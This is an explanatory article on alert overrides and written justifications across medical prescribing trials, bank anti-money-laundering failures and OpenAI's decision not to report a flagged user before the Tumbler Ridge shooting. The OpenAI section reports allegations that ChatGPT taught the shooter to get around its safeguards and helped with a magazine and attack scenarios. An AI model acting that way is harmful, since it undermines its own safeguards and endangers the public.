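Prescribing in the control group fell by 11 points without any of the interventions, perhaps because the clinicians had just read the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. So well over half of the 18-point fall in the justification group would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 7 points are still a large effect for an intervention as simple as a text box.

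In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), the antibiotic prescribing rate for the same kind of infection fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, but none of the interventions had a significant effect on it. A hospital that had introduced the justification box for everyone, without a control group, would have seen a large drop and attributed it to the box.

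Clinicians could have avoided the prompt by recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable, such as sinusitis. Relabelling alone would have moved prescriptions from one diagnosis to another without reducing the total. In the pilot, the antibiotic rate for all respiratory infections together also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%, which suggests that relabelling does not fully explain the result.

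### After the prompts stopped

Linder and colleagues followed the practices for another year after the interventions ended. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the results, with slightly different figures for the end of the trial. The inappropriate prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

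The peer comparison group did better: its rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, still clearly below the control group's. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers suggested that the emails had led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. Clinicians in the justification group may instead have been avoiding an awkward note, and had less reason to hold back once the notes stopped.

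Another trial, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024), tested prompts that drew attention to the harms of unnecessary care and appealed to clinicians' concern for their reputations. The prompts targeted prostate cancer blood tests in men aged 76 or over, urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over, and excessive diabetes treatment in patients aged 75 or over (I.M. Matters, *Decision support intervention for clinicians helped decrease low-value care*, 2024). Across 60 practices, all three kinds of overuse were less common in the group with prompts (HealthDay, *Clinician Decision Support Can Reduce Unspecified Testing in Primary Care*, 2024). Results were mixed after the prompts ended.

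When the prompts ended, the effect on prostate tests faded but the effect on urine tests lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Some habits may survive without supervision, but an organisation shouldn't rely on this. If a police force required written reasons for a year and then dropped the rule, its officers might soon return to their old habits.

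### An alert that was nearly impossible to override

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger measure at two hospitals in Philadelphia, where computers began to block orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take this antibiotic. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the outcome in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

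The alert stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". A clinician could override it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering the one accepted reason, preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all junior doctors, to either the new alert or the existing phone calls.

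The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. Of the 194 alerts shown to clinicians, 57% succeeded, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group, which the computer recorded but did not show. This measure can overstate the alert's success, because a clinician who phoned the pharmacy and got the drug 20 minutes later would still count as a success. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by chance differences in timing. It narrowed after the first three months but had not disappeared by the end.

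The trial was supposed to last seven months. The university's review board, which protects research participants, ended it early because four patients had not received drugs they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, another waited one day for warfarin, and a third waited three days for warfarin. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The researchers found no infections or blood clots caused by the delays.

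Before the trial, the same board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the study on condition that the researchers check for harm every month, and they found the four cases through those checks. A hospital that installed the alert without a trial would have seen far fewer dangerous prescriptions and might never have checked whether patients were missing prescriptions they needed.

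The alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four delays affected about one patient in 13. The researchers had looked for delays, but nobody had counted how many patients the alert saved from bleeding, so Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm. The board's caution is understandable, because a patient who needs warfarin can develop a dangerous clot without it, but the board had no measure of the benefit to compare with the delays.

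Strom later told HCPLive that hard stops should be used "extremely judiciously", for cases with no acceptable exception. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The US border agency's rule for exact matches nearly meets this standard, because inspectors rarely have a good reason for an exception. Warfarin is different because some patients urgently need both drugs.

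For alerts with legitimate exceptions, it would be safer to let the doctor proceed at once with a written reason, which a pharmacist would read within the hour. A patient who urgently needed the drug would then get it, and a careless doctor would still have to answer for the order. The pharmacist might occasionally be too late to prevent harm, but bleeding from a drug interaction usually takes more than an hour to develop.

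### Why some reasons change decisions

Doctors in both Boston and Riyadh were prompted for a reason, but those in Boston risked much more by giving an empty answer. Their colleagues could see the note, and leaving the box blank also produced an embarrassing entry. In Riyadh, a doctor could choose "no overridden reason selected" and continue.

The amount of work also differed. A doctor who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to write a reason, so following the guideline was the quickest option, but at the south-western police department, intervening took more work than closing an alert. For a required reason to be effective, organisations should make the recommended action at least as easy as giving a reason for not taking it.

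How often the prompt is right also matters. Antibiotics almost never help someone with flu, so a doctor who tried to justify prescribing them would usually have struggled to find a good reason. The Riyadh doctors were usually right to override, and after they had explained the same warfarin tablets many times, it was reasonable to type "CCCC" instead of explaining them again.

The antibiotic trial does not prove which of these features mattered most. The suggested alternatives also interrupted the doctor but did not ask for a reason, and their effect could have been due to chance. Peer comparison involved no alert and worked about as well as the justification. These results suggest that doctors changed their prescribing because they cared what others would think of them, but the estimated effects of the three interventions were too similar to rank with confidence.

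If visible reasons work through reputation, they will work only where their readers would disapprove of a bad one. Doctors broadly agree that antibiotics don't cure flu, so they would probably disapprove of a colleague's bad reason for prescribing them. Austin's police supervisors saw little use in their department's alerts, so a sergeant who dismisses one loses no standing with them. Police departments may therefore need readers from outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, before written reasons have much effect. Jurors can also see a written reason if someone sues, which may make its author more careful or simply more guarded.

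Requiring people to write down their reasons may improve the record without improving much else. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (2024), a review of 54 randomised trials in primary care, found that prompts may help clinicians write fuller and more accurate notes, but the evidence that they improved patients' health was less consistent.

### Newer trials

Recent studies suggest that the success with antibiotics is hard to repeat. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (2025) reviewed 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments, and found favourable results in 12. In *When Nudges Don't Budge* (2025), a randomised trial, prompts encouraging clinicians to take patients off drugs did not significantly change prescribing. The researchers then read clinicians' responses to the prompts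 to learn why they had resisted. A short prompt may be too weak to get clinicians to stop a drug that a patient already takes, which is a bigger step than declining to start an antibiotic.

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes a planned trial of opioid prescribing that combines a machine learning prediction with a required reason, much as a police force might require a reason alongside a risk score. An algorithm will identify primary care patients with an elevated risk of overdose. Their clinicians will have to give a reason for starting an opioid for someone who has had none in the past year, ordering more than the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine, or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative.

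The researchers plan to enrol about 800 patients and randomly assign their practices to one of three groups. Clinicians in the first group see nothing new, and those in the second see only a flag on the patient's record. Clinicians in the third group see the flag, must give a justification, and get prompts that make them choose between options.

The flag does not interrupt the clinician, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) found that randomised trials support only alerts that do. Comparing the two groups that see the flag should show how much difference it makes to add interruptions to a risk score. It won't isolate the effect of having to write a reason, because the clinicians who must write one also get the other prompts.

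## Bank alerts and penalties for leaving them unread

American banks that ignore alerts risk much heavier penalties than the doctors in the medical trials, who risked little more than an awkward note in a patient's record. Some banks have paid hundreds of millions of dollars over suspicious transactions that nobody examined, and in 2020 the US Treasury personally fined a manager for his part in one such case.

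### From a deposit to a report

Banks use software to search customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Each rule in the software describes a suspicious pattern, and a transaction that fits it produces an alert. One such pattern is structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to stay under a reporting limit. US banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 in a day, and arranging transactions to avoid that report is illegal.

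Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 on three Mondays in a row and the software raises an alert. An analyst checks the account's history and what the bank knows about the business. If the café has always taken about that much over a weekend, the analyst closes the alert. If its takings have tripled for no obvious reason, the analyst escalates the alert to an investigator. The bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main anti-money-laundering law.

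An alert alone doesn't oblige a bank to report anything. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against US Bank gives the legal test. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, unless it finds a reasonable explanation. The deadline is normally 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. The words "reason to suspect" can cover transactions that nobody at the bank has looked at.

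Banks are not allowed to reveal that they have reported a customer. A customer reported by mistake therefore can't complain, unlike a driver whom police wrongly stop. A launderer whom the bank misses doesn't want to complain. Banks could prevent some errors of both kinds by asking customers where their money came from. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that banks may ask such questions without breaking the secrecy rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

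### US Bank's fixed number of alerts

From at least 2009 until 2014, US Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank had 22 monitoring rules and capped the alerts from the six that generated the most. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. Cook County's monitoring staff also had too many alerts, but US Bank responded by having its software produce fewer.

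A high cut-off is reasonable if few alerts below it deserve attention. From 2007, US Bank staff checked this by regularly investigating a sample of alerts just below the bank's limits, and many turned out to be reportable.

| Check | What reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own tests, year to November 2011 | Alerts just below the limits | An average of 50% led to a report |
| Review of wire transfers, June 2013 | More than 57,000 customers with alerts, including some duplicates | The bank had reviewed fewer than 100 |
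| Outside consultant, about 2014 | 68 accounts below the limits | 26 (38%) showed activity with no reasonable explanation |
| Reviews of past transactions after the caps ended | 24,179 additional alerts | 2,121 late reports |

If half the alerts just below the cut-off lead to a report, investigators find one reportable case for every two alerts they review. Few alert systems in police work or medicine come close to that precision. Employees repeatedly asked for lower thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they kept revealing the problem.

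About 9% of the additional alerts from the reviews of past transactions led to a report, a much lower share than in the tests, probably because the reviews covered many more transactions, while the tests had sampled only those just below the cut-off. A report isn't proof of a crime, and a bank under investigation has a motive to report anything doubtful, so some of the 2,121 reports may have been unnecessary. The earlier tests are more convincing because the bank had no such motive then, and every report they produced strengthened the case for hiring more staff.

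The bank also suppressed repeat alerts. An account that had set off an alert could not set off another under the same system of rules for 90 days, however suspicious its transactions became. In 2013, a limited review of three of the rules found that this had blocked about 6,900 alerts that the reviewers considered "productive".

Managers knew about the caps and hid them from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator. In December 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer deleted those references.

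The bank also failed to act fully on a warning from one of its own investigators. In 2011 the investigator looked into Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business, and told supervisors that he "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of his accounts but left others open and opened new ones, which received another $176 million from the business. It did not report him until after prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

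In February 2018 the bank's parent company agreed to pay $613 million. iNFOnews' *US Bank pays $613 million over money laundering charges* breaks this down as $453 million to the Treasury through the federal prosecutors in New York, $75 million to the Comptroller, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. Prosecutors also filed two criminal charges but agreed to drop them after two years if the company kept to the agreement.

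### The fine on Michael LaFontaine

On 4 March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, US Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. He was the first bank compliance officer FinCEN had penalised for failing to prevent this kind of breakdown, according to *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

FinCEN said that two subordinates had told LaFontaine they thought the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and that the Comptroller had warned the bank about such caps several times. It argued that he had failed to prevent the violations despite these warnings. Its director, Kenneth Blanco, said LaFontaine's actions had stopped the bank from properly filing "many, many" reports.

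Fining an analyst would have made little sense. Analysts couldn't read alerts that the software had suppressed or hire colleagues to read more of them. Some of the bank's staff had found the problem, measured it and asked their superiors to fix it. Managers had decided to limit the alerts, and they benefited from the savings. FinCEN had blamed the bank, when announcing its penalty, for choosing to cap alerts "rather than to increase capacity".

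Managers don't always control their budgets, however. If a risk officer asks for 20 more investigators and the chief executive refuses, fining the risk officer punishes the wrong person. The officer's best protection is to have both the request and the refusal in writing. But when a new head of US Bank's anti-money-laundering programme emailed concerns about unmonitored money transfers in December 2012, the chief compliance officer dismissed them and reprimanded him for putting them in an email.

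It's hard to tell how much the fine deterred other managers. It came nearly six years after the caps ended and was less than 0.1% of what the company had paid. But a personal fine gives a manager a more direct reason to act on a warning than a company fine, which shareholders pay for.

### Transactions that the software never checked

US Bank's software at least searched the transactions that the caps affected, whereas TD Bank left out most of its transactions. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank excluded all domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers such as wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction from monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored.

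Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. Five bank employees helped one of the networks, so better software alone might not have stopped it. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. Its penalties from all federal agencies totaled more than $3 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

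TD Bank's monitoring software did not cover most of the money passing through the bank, so analysts could have read every alert on the day it arrived and still known nothing about that money. An auditor who checked only the analysts' work could have found no fault with it. To find the failure, someone had to compare the bank's transaction types with those the software covered.

The $670 million was a tiny part of the $18.3 trillion, so monitoring everything would have produced many false alerts. That might justify lighter checks on low-risk payments, but cost also strongly influenced the bank's choices. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes how the bank postponed and cancelled necessary projects to keep to a "flat cost paradigm" and hardly changed its monitoring from 2014 to 2022.

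The US fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for a similar failure. OCCRP's *US Fines UBS Record $125M for 'Willful' Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2026) reported that the firm had not monitored more than $10 billion in foreign currency transfers. FinCEN had already penalised the firm in 2018 over its monitoring.

### The guidance of October 2025

Regulators have become less demanding about how banks document individual decisions. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four federal banking regulators issued joint guidance saying there was "no requirement or expectation" that a bank document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN had encouraged such records in 2006 without requiring them. If a bank still wants to keep a record, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complicated cases.

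The guidance did not change the law, but banks had complained that the voluntary records had become compulsory in practice. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for financial intelligence, acknowledged in September 2025 that regulators had expected "an increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. FinCEN had also suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, which over time became an expectation that they separately review every customer they had reported. Regulators said in the 2025 guidance that these separate reviews were not required.

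When FinCEN announced the guidance, Hurley also said that banks' reports should give law enforcement the most useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise". To judge how much of the system is noise, we would need to know how many reports banks file, how many investigators use and how much time banks spend explaining decisions not to file. Neither the guidance nor the announcement includes those figures.

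Some reports are clearly useful. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of digital-asset investment scams based on 33,904 reports, filed between September 2023 and December 2025, that covered about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. The analysis shows that reports can reveal a pattern no single bank could see, but it doesn't show how many of these reports led to an investigation or how many reports on other subjects went unused.

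### What a written reason is worth

The main argument for recording why a bank did not file a suspicious activity report (SAR) is that the decision can then be audited. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that FinCEN originally encouraged these records for internal review and audit. Reviewers can use them to check an analyst's reasoning and see whether the same poor excuse keeps appearing.

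Banks need these notes less than the police do, though, because the transactions themselves stay on record. A police supervisor can't watch a traffic stop afterward unless a camera recorded it, but a bank can examine a customer's payments years later. US Bank's reviews of 1.7 billion past transactions in ordinary accounts found reportable ones that no analyst had seen, so no notes existed for them.

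A note is most useful when it records something the payments don't show. If the café owner told the analyst that she had started catering for weddings, a reviewer who sees only the deposits might wrongly conclude that the analyst was careless. One sentence about the conversation would prevent that, and the reviewer could check it against the café's invoices.

The main argument against requiring a reason is that it encourages defensive filing, in which a bank reports a transaction mainly to protect itself from criticism. US Bank's penalty, about $289,000 for each of its 2,121 late reports, suggests how strong that motive could be. If a report takes $500 of staff time to write, nearly 600 useless reports would cost a bank about as much as one penalty of that size.

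That calculation greatly overstates the risk of an honest mistake. US Bank paid penalties for years of deliberate limits and concealment, and its reviews covered only part of that period. But a cautious compliance officer may still see little to gain from leaving a doubtful transaction unreported. The bank pays to write a needless report, but government investigators must read it or search past it, and the innocent customer's details go into a government database.

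Requiring a reason only for not filing adds to the pressure to file. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, earlier guidance suggested that banks document both decisions to file and decisions not to file. A report already has to describe what was suspicious, so most of the extra paperwork would have concerned decisions not to file. Dropping the expectation to document them should therefore reduce defensive filing somewhat, but it may also lead analysts to close alerts more carelessly. Regulators have not published a comparison of banks that kept documenting these decisions with banks that stopped.

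Records of reviews can also be false. In March 2026 FinCEN fined the stockbroking firm Canaccord Genuity $80 million. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that until late 2021 four employees had to review more than 100 different monitoring reports, though all had other duties and none had done this work before. Some of the key reports went unread for up to four years. BNN Bloomberg's *Canaccord Genuity fined record US$80 million in U.S. over compliance lapses* (2026) reported that two compliance employees falsified records to make it look as though the firm was reviewing the reports. Canaccord admitted the facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

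Canaccord's managers could have noticed the problem without reading the forged paperwork. Many of the monitoring reports had led to no escalations in several years, and neither of the two managers responsible asked why, according to FinCEN's findings in Global Relay's *Canaccord Genuity fined record $80m by US regulators*. A long run without escalations might mean that a rule is useless or that nobody is reading its results, and both need attention.

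Requiring written reasons from the managers who decide what analysts see would be more useful. US Bank had 22 monitoring rules, so it would have needed only 22 explanations, each giving the reason for one rule's cut-off and the latest test results from just below it. A manager who kept a cut-off when half the alerts below it were reportable would have had to defend that decision in writing. TD Bank would have had to list the types of transaction it didn't monitor and justify each one. This would take far less work than a note on every closed alert, and it wouldn't give analysts a reason to file needless reports.

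### Rules proposed in 2026

Regulators now want to focus on failures of this size. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that a bank with a properly designed anti-money-laundering programme should generally face enforcement action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the October 2025 guidance as an earlier step in the same reform. Three other banking regulators made matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The new rules were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

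The change would make an honest mistake over one customer less risky for a bank, which should weaken the motive for defensive filing. Regulators could still punish caps like US Bank's, because they affected thousands of alerts over several years. But regulators would have to find the systemic failure first, and US Bank hid its caps for years.

An independent check of the software might have exposed them sooner. The Comptroller pointed out in 2008 that the bank had not validated its monitoring system, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was not independent. The bank then had the system's manager write the validation and asked a colleague to read and sign it. The manager told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and that, until regulators insisted on one, "you are sufficient".

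FinCEN's proposal would still require independent testing by people who are "truly independent" of the staff they check. But FinCEN would also tell the testers not to replace a bank's judgement with their own. FinCEN says it shares the industry's concerns about applying the general rules for checking banks' models to anti-money-laundering work, and has asked for comments. The Comptroller relied on an earlier version of those rules when it told US Bank to validate its software.

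## OpenAI's flagged account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

US banks must report a transaction when they have "reason to suspect" a crime, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its own test to decide whether to tell the police about a user. In June 2025 it banned the account of a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for misuse related to violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

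### A ban without a report

OpenAI explained its handling of the account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's artificial intelligence minister, 16 days after the attack. According to O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her for breaking the rules but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

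OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process as it worked in April 2026. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for closer review. OpenAI fully investigates a small number of cases, rating the risk against set criteria. It notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people.

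OpenAI's staff did more with this alert than many of the police supervisors and parole officers in earlier cases, because they read it and banned the account. But a ban only stops someone from using ChatGPT. The police could have visited her home or looked for guns, so an effective response depended on OpenAI reporting her to them.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account, staff review it, and OpenAI bans it | OpenAI |
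| 2025 | About a dozen employees debate telling the police | Company sources in a press report |
| 2025 | Someone senior rejects two recommendations to tell the police | Alleged in lawsuits |
| Date not public | Van Rootselaar uses a second account, which OpenAI misses | OpenAI |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting | Police |
| 11 February | OpenAI meets provincial officials and does not mention the chats | Press report |
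| After the shooting | OpenAI contacts the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | OpenAI and the RCMP |

The Wall Street Journal reported the employees' debate. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises that report and adds that the chats had described gun violence over several days. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the RCMP has confirmed OpenAI contacted them only after the attack.

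### Who made the decision

The lawsuits are less favorable to OpenAI than the letter. The families' suit says that OpenAI flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). That phrase may only be the name of a category that covers both talk about guns and actual plans. If so, it doesn't contradict the company's reason for not calling the police, because a reviewer could agree that a chat belonged in the category and still find no credible plan.

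A more serious allegation is that staff wanted to call the police and their superiors refused. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two such recommendations were rejected. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that other plaintiffs blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a political strategist, and that OpenAI denies this. British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province bases this claim on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal.

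The threshold was probably too high if the reviewers concluded that the account didn't meet it. But if they concluded that the account did meet it and executives overruled them, a lower threshold might have changed nothing. In his letter, O'Leary gives the company's reason but doesn't say who made the final decision. A note written by that person at the time would be the best evidence of which happened.

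Outsiders have also struggled to check the reason against the chats. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist later revealed some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards. The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

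In December 2026 an amended lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had helped the shooter 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and had generated elaborate mass shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). If that is true, the timing of the chats matters. If reviewers had seen the help with the magazine in June 2025, they could hardly have said there was no sign of planning. If the help came later, through the second account, OpenAI's main failure was not noticing that a banned user had returned.

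### The trouble with "imminent"

The attack came about eight months after the ban. Few people would call an attack eight months away imminent, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly and still passed over someone who went on to kill. Imminence is a good test for an emergency dispatcher, who has to decide whether to send a car now, but a poor one for a reviewer assessing a user who keeps returning to the same violent fantasy and might act on it next week, next year or never.

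OpenAI has since loosened the test. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for a user who may be dangerous but never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

That is a significant admission, but an easy one to make after the killings. A better test would mix her chats from before the ban with those of a few hundred other flagged users and give them to reviewers who don't know the case. The new criteria would look useful if the reviewers picked out her account and 10 others. If they picked out 200 others as well as hers, OpenAI would have to decide whether it was willing to report all of them.

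OpenAI had begun revising the criteria some months before the letter, and perhaps before the attack. The letter doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts that the company had already banned. A review of old cases might have brought this account to the police in time. Solomon asked for a similar review in March, when he told Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was sensible, although it left OpenAI to review its own decisions.

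Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but the company learned of hers only after her name became public, and then gave the account to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds that the software uses to flag violence.

### Demands and lawsuits

Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February and afterwards expressed disappointment that they had heard no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The letter followed two days later. Besides the changes to its criteria, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary,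 and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Reading the protocols should show whether the rules are sensible, but the institute would also need to see some of the decisions to find out whether staff follow them.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked Ottawa for enforceable national rules on when all AI companies must report a credible risk. Under such rules, OpenAI could no longer set its own threshold, and its competitors would have to meet the same one. According to NPR, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, has argued that the case shows the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report threats.

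The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more in early September. British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province says the costs it has had to pay include a replacement school and mental health care. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee (2026) says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

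### Two hundred referrals, out of how many?

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or just over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not say how many accounts it had banned.

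The total therefore can't show whether OpenAI now reports too many people or too few. If its staff fully investigated 250 cases that quarter, they referred most of them. If they investigated 20,000, they referred about one in 100, and the decisions to examine would be those not to refer the rest.

OpenAI publishes more about some other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child safety in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. There is no reason to expect a similar number of reports about threats of violence, because identifying a threat takes judgement, while software can recognise a known image of child abuse by matching it against a database. The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the same period. In the previous six months OpenAI received 10 and disclosed data in response to one.

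OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular statistics. The most useful would be the numbers of full investigations and referrals, and how often the police found a real threat.

### The case for having to defend silence

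Outsiders rarely learn when a company decides not to report a user, just as they rarely learn of the correct matches that police officers dismiss. The public found out about OpenAI's decision only because Van Rootselaar went on to kill people and journalists learned of the ban.

A duty to record these decisions need not be a great burden. It could apply only to cases that reach a full investigation, which OpenAI says are a limited subset. Staff already rate the risk in those cases, so they would only need to add the reason for not calling the police and the name of the person who decided.

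However, a written reason might not have changed this decision. Staff had already discussed the account, and someone could have written that there was no credible and imminent planning. The note might have made a difference if an executive had to sign it after two colleagues recommended the opposite, or if someone outside the company was going to read it.

### The case against more reports

People discuss violence with a chatbot for many reasons, such as writing a crime novel, asking about the news or venting about a former boss. OpenAI acknowledged in its April post that its software can detect a warning sign without identifying the intent behind it. Planned killings are also so rare among hundreds of millions of users that, if OpenAI reported people to police at a much lower threshold, most of them would be harmless, and police would visit some of them over a short story.

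A referral can do serious harm even if the police have good reason to act on it. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

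OpenAI linked to a report of this case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The dates suggest that OpenAI made the referral before July, so it was probably not one of the 200. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for things he never meant to do. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators had little basis for telling which, because the man's words mean something different if the chatbot had suggested a role-play. Any referral should include both sides of the conversation.

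Fear of the police may also stop people from asking for help. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and ChatGPT can direct that person to a crisis line. If users believe that such a confession could bring armed officers, some will keep quiet. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because people leave no record of what they decide not to type. OpenAI's newer safeguards could make users more reluctant. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts when this happens repeatedly.

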